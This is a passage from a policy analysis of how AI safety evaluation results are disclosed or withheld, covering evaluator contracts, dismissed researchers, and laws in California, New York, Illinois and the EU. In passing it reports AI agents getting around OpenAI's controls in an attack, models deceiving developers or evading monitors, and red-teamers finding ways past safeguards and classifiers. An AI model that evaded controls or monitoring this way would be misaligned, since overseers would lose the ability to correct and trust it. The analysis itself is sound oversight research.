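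Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction is partly reasonable, since an employee may be repeating a rumour. But some facts, such as a manager ignoring a spoken warning, may be known only from what employees say. Apollo's right to tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something is therefore valuable.

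OpenAI also limits whom Apollo can talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee outside an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that the company can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property.

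Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the one OpenAI mainly blamed for the Hugging Face attack. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will publish some findings, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its own researchers are the "primary audience". METR will examine one large training run, which OpenAI acknowledged was less than METR had proposed.

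In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". thezvi welcomes the November agreements but argues that they fall well short of that promise. He also points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

| Arrangement in 2026 | What the developer can keep from the public | What evaluators can tell readers about it |
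|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Any non-public information about itself, and its participation if it left early | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant, but not a company's exit |
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | Any non-public information beyond the scope and general terms | Whether important information is missing |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details within it | Nothing about redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
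| Anthropic's first tier (SecureBio) | The whole review, by refusing approval | No stated right to discuss redactions |
| Anthropic's second tier | Passages it requires evaluators to redact | Their objections to redactions |
| Anthropic's third tier (METR) | Narrowly defined passages | Their objections to redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, and employees' statements that it won't confirm and Apollo can't verify | How redactions affect the conclusions, and any refusal to confirm |

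### The October dismissals

The terms also affect employees, because evaluators learn a lot from talking to them. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was really dismissed for warning about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

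OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It promised to keep working with outside assessors.

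The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of passing information about the design of its models, partly in self-deleting messages, to Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood scientist who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The inquiry reportedly began after a September article about the design of a new model. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that the three deny being the source of that article.

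OpenAI would have had a legitimate reason to dismiss employees who secretly passed on its designs, but it has published no evidence that the employees it dismissed did so. Such silence is normal in an employment dispute, though it leaves outsiders unable to tell who is right. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. If they don't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal, they can't tell which conversations are safe. OpenAI's list of approved contacts gives some employees clear permission to talk, but it also discourages the rest.

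### What readers can infer from a published review

A favourable review can still be informative when companies are able to suppress unfavourable ones. Suppose that half of all developers manage a certain risk well, and that a review is favourable nine times in ten for a well-run developer and three times in ten for a badly run one. After reading a favourable review, a reader should be 75 per cent confident that the developer is well run, up from 50 per cent. This is true even if every unfavourable review is suppressed, provided that each developer gets only one review.

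If developers can seek up to three independent reviews and publish only the first favourable one, a badly run developer will get a favourable review about 66 per cent of the time. The reader's confidence should then be only about 60 per cent.

Silent withdrawal does even more to hide which developers did badly. Suppose readers think 40 per cent of developers have had a single review, and every unfavourable review goes unpublished. A developer with no published review then has a 42 per cent chance of being well run, only slightly below the 50 per cent readers started with, because it more probably had no review than failed one. If a public record showed that a review had begun but never been published, as registration does for drug trials, the chance would fall to about 13 per cent.

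Real cases would be less clear-cut, since evaluators sometimes fall ill or run out of time, and a developer shouldn't look guilty when that happens. A record would also have to include an expected publication date, or a developer could claim for years that the work was still in progress.

Even a brief record of an evaluation can be useful. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its evaluations, states that Apollo examined a version of Claude Opus 4.6 but declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo made this decision, not Anthropic, and the entry does not imply that the model did badly. But readers know that Apollo looked at the model and did not clear it, which they would not have known if Apollo had withdrawn without saying so.

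A record would not fix everything, because a company that can leave at any time has bargaining power even if it never leaves. An evaluator who wants to publish anything may soften the text to keep the company from leaving. A favourable review is weaker evidence if the evaluator would have written nearly the same thing about a worse company.

### Trade secrets and the fear of deterring developers

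Developers have reason to worry about their secrets. An evaluator working among a company's engineers may see valuable methods unrelated to the review, and may later work for a rival. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and, in a separate incident, probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a developer could fairly ask how well such a small organisation can protect secrets.

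Most of this concerns what evaluators take away with them, which a developer can control without controlling their conclusions. During the test of OpenAI's monitoring, for example, the evaluators used company devices that never left the premises. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them and making them wait before they join a competitor.

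Deciding what to publish is hard when the secret is itself relevant to safety. The September article that reportedly led to the dismissals described a design said to improve a model's performance while making its reasoning harder for people to see. Competitors would like to know how the design works, but anyone judging whether OpenAI can supervise the model needs to know that its reasoning is harder to see. An evaluator could report this without explaining the design, if the contract allows it. Readers would still have to trust the developer and the evaluator about what they left out, so it matters whether the evaluator can object publicly to a redaction.

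The other argument for lenient terms is that strict ones would make developers stop inviting evaluators. METR offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and no company has to take part unless a law requires an audit. A review can do some good even if nobody outside the company ever reads it. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found in the safeguards it was using, though neither group has verified this. If strict terms had prevented that review, the weaknesses might still be there.

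It is hard to know how many developers strict terms would deter. Anthropic accepted fairly strict ones for METR in October, under public pressure and after Amodei had committed himself in writing. OpenAI agreed to weaker ones a month later, and outsiders can't tell whether it would have refused stronger ones. But the risk of deterring developers doesn't justify every concession. A developer might reasonably refuse to let an evaluator publish details of its security. It would have more trouble explaining why the review itself must be kept secret, since the purpose and dates reveal no trade secret.

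### Proposed standards

In September, evaluators published an open letter setting out their own minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In October, METR also proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

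Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, a research organisation, make the most detailed recommendations. They want evaluators to work inside developers continuously and publish detailed reports at least four times a year. A developer could correct factual errors and redact sensitive information, but not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Developers would have to tell evaluators why they refused any request for information, and publish which of the evaluators' recommendations they planned to adopt.

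Charnock and colleagues would rather have a guarantee that developers can't block publication at all, but they also discuss a compromise for developers that won't agree to one. An exit clause would let a developer block the findings, but the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the review, so the developer couldn't withdraw silently. Charnock and colleagues warn that the public could mistake the mere fact of a review for evidence that it found no problems.

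Some of their proposals concern the evaluators themselves. Contracts would protect them from lawsuits over honest testing within the agreed limits and preserve any legal right to blow the whistle. Evaluators would disclose conflicts of interest and avoid payments that depend on the result. Some would also rotate between reviews, although few people are qualified to do this work.

Publication alone may not get a problem fixed. Charnock and colleagues therefore want a named senior employee to be accountable for the developer's response, and serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board or another oversight body. They also propose that, as the practice matures, evaluators be able to take the worst cases to a government body, though they accept that this could make developers less willing to give evaluators access.

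## What the law requires AI developers to report

A contract with an outside evaluator binds only a developer that chooses to sign it, but since January 2026 California has required the largest AI developers to publish some of their safety results. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026. All four sets of rules require developers to report some unfavourable results, but often only to officials who keep them confidential.

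### California's SB 53

The California law applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including later fine-tuning. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results no later than the day they release a model, and can do so in a system card. A delay like xAI's six weeks in publishing Grok 4's card would now be illegal for a developer of this size.

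The duty covers bad results as well as good ones, but only from assessments of catastrophic risk that the developer carried out under its own safety framework. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The duty would therefore not cover a test showing that a chatbot encouraged suicidal teenagers, one at a time, to kill themselves.

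The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that summarised nine reassuring tests but left out an alarming tenth would probably break this rule, unless it could show that it had acted reasonably and in good faith.

A developer may redact what it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can therefore tell that something was removed, which some of the evaluators' 2026 agreements do not guarantee.

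Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Most categories in the definition require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can count without such harm, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The developer is the first to judge whether these conditions are met, much as DuPont decided for itself which findings met the threshold for telling the EPA.

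### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of California's definitions and duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so developers can't gain time by prolonging an investigation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and may add reporting requirements by regulation.

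Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). It is the first American law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The version that passed the state Senate starts the audits in 2028 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises.

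The developer then has 30 days to publish the audit report with redactions. It sends the state the same redacted copy, so officials may learn no more than the public does. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily, and the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave developers' frameworks suggest that many are undemanding.

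### The European rules

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, document the results for the Commission's AI Office and report serious incidents without undue delay.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. Developers that sign it give the AI Office a report on each model, including its evaluation results, by the time they put the model on the market. They publish a summary only if the public needs one to assess or reduce systemic risks. Charnock and colleagues note that the code also requires evaluations by qualified independent evaluators. European officials therefore see more than Californian officials do, but the public may learn less under European law than under California's.

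| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ calculations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | 10²⁵ calculations |
| Unfavourable results on catastrophic or systemic risk | Public summary by release | Public summary by release | Public summary by release | Report to the AI Office by release; public summary only if needed |
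| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary to the state, normally every three months | Same, on a schedule the state accepts | Same, on a schedule the state accepts | No separate regular filing |
| Serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Redaction | Allowed in public documents, with reasons | Allowed in public documents, with reasons | Allowed in public documents and in the state's copy of the audit | Allowed in public summaries; almost none in the AI Office's copy |
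| Employees who speak | Protection for safety staff who go to officials or superiors | No clause in the act; general state law applies | Protection and confidential channels | EU whistleblower directive, which also covers contractors |

### Penalties and alleged breaches

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only large developers are liable for them. A smaller company with a frontier model must also report incidents, but neither act sets a fine for not reporting them.

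A developer with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. Under the AI Act, it could be fined up to $600 million, because the maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American acts also have no daily penalty for a late safety report. At the $27,500 a day that DuPont risked over its cord blood finding, penalties would pass $1 million after 37 days. In California the maximum is the same whether a report is a day late or a year late, though a court can consider the severity of the violation.

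SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of doing so by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cyberattacks, and the watchdog argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI had not applied. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. Developers write these frameworks themselves, and any ambiguity in them makes a violation harder to prove.

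No court has ruled on California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face. To prove that OpenAI owed the state an incident report under SB 53, a prosecutor would have to show that the attack meets a definition that mostly requires death or injury. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but the prosecutor would also have to show that they deceived the company and that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. New reporting rules in New York and Illinois don't take effect until January.

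### What employees may say, and to whom

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. A developer may not punish them for this or make them sign a contract that forbids it.

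If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a high standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

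The protection does not cover telling a journalist or an outside evaluator, so it would not apply to the conversations that two of OpenAI's dismissed researchers say the company held against them. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, although contractors may do much of a developer's testing. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law. In New York, all employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, because the RAISE Act has no clause on employees.

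Illinois gives employees stronger internal reporting rights than the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The difference matters most for unpublished results, because an employee may be the only person willing to tell the state that a filing is incomplete.

### A dangerous model that stays inside the company

Suppose a large developer tests a new frontier model before release and finds that it could give expert help to someone making a biological weapon. The developer decides not to sell the model, but its engineers start using it every day to write code.

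In California, the developer does not have to publish anything, because that duty begins when it makes a model available to others. The finding is also not an incident, since the model has not harmed or deceived anyone. The developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. If it made the discovery just after a quarterly filing, the state might not learn of it for three months.

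Even then, the summary might omit the finding. The developer could argue that internal use carries little risk because only vetted engineers have access, and report that conclusion without mentioning the test. Leaving the test out would be much harder to justify if it had found that the model could evade its monitors, since that danger exists mainly inside the company. Charnock and colleagues observe that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what developers should disclose about models they use internally.

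New York's rule is nearly the same, except that the state must agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one. But the RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it would not cover a model developed and used only in San Francisco. In Illinois, an auditor might come across the test from 2028. If the developer had followed its framework and filed its summaries, though, the auditor could report that the developer had complied without mentioning what the model can do.

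The European rules for a model used only inside a company depend on what it is used for. Most duties under the AI Act begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and one of the act's recitals excludes purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes the software for a commercial chatbot may be essential to that product, while one that helps with basic research probably isn't. If the developer later released the model in Europe, its report to the AI Office would have to describe its internal uses of the model, including in building or testing other models.

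The public would probably learn nothing from any of these rules while the model stayed in-house. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the risk assessments for internal models public, but legislators replaced that requirement with the confidential summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. The annual report that the state must produce from January 2027 covers incidents, not internal-use filings.

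### Results that stop at the government

Governments also test AI systems and, like companies, can withhold unfavourable results. In October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Humane Intelligence organised a two-day exercise at a conference in Arlington, Virginia. About 40 researchers tried to break several AI systems, including Meta's Llama model and a security product from Robust Intelligence. They found 139 new ways past the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises a WIRED investigation.

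NIST never published the finished report. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, and another theory was that the government had shifted its focus to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. The evidence on motive is anonymous and partly guesswork, but nobody disputes that the report existed. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too, so one administration's politics are less likely to be the full explanation.

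Representatives of the companies attended the exercise, so they could learn about the weaknesses in their own products. Other developers and customers could not, until WIRED described some of the findings in 2025. They also missed a finding about NIST's own guidance on AI risks, which the participants had used to plan their tests. Some of its categories were reportedly too vague to be useful. Publishing that finding would have informed people who relied on the guidance without helping attackers.

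The federal government's current tests are more secretive by design. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House had finished its testing framework by early August but kept it confidential, and in September it still had not said when it would publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive volunteered that the company had submitted Astra and found the process "productive", but did not say what the testers had found. If another developer says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether its model did badly or was never tested.

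The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, has asked the White House to publish the framework. One argument for keeping some of it secret is that a developer that knows the exact questions can train a model to pass. That argument doesn't apply to the list of risks the government tests for or the standard it expects models to meet.

The case for confidential reports to a regulator is stronger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that many details about safety and security should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. Developers may also be franker, and more willing to test, if customers and rivals won't read the results. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the prospect of having to publish bad news is what discourages testing. Confidential access can also lead to repairs. Charnock and colleagues recount that Anthropic and OpenAI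 let British and American government testers examine unreleased versions of the classifiers that protect their models. The testers found several ways around the classifiers, and the companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards.

A confidential report helps only if the regulator reads it, understands it and acts on it. DuPont's public reports on GenX sat in the EPA's database for years while the chemical got into drinking water. If a state agency neglects a secret filing, nobody outside can point this out. The summaries that California receives are also the developer's own account. Brundage and colleagues doubt that outsiders should trust companies to check "their own homework", and they warn that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings, a fault that confidential summaries can share.

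Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors see the confidential evidence, publish their conclusions, and give a full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. A state could also publish how many internal-use filings it had received, from whom and when, without revealing their contents. The three state laws don't require this.

### Duties before and after the test

None of the four sets of rules makes a developer register a safety test before running it, as the sponsor of a clinical trial must. The closest equivalent is the published framework, in which a large developer explains how it will decide whether a model is dangerous. If the developer materially changes its framework, the American laws require it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can find out if it has moved a threshold after a bad result. This is a little like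 naming a trial's main measure in advance. But a framework need not list particular tests or dates, and readers usually can't tell from it that a result is missing.

Europe also requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the 10²⁵ threshold, which can be before training ends. New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement, but it will identify the company and its owners rather than its models or tests. Illinois will require an audit every year, so the public will be able to tell if one is missing. Filings on internal use are also regular, but only officials can tell if one is missing.

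The other duties apply once a model is released or an incident occurs. A developer must publish a summary of results when it releases a model, and because the release is public, anyone can see if the summary is missing. Incident reports are closer to the chemical reports under section 8(e), since the developer has to recognise that something has happened and decide that it is serious enough to report. Outsiders won't know a report is due unless the victim speaks up or researchers find traces of the incident first, as with the German wiki.
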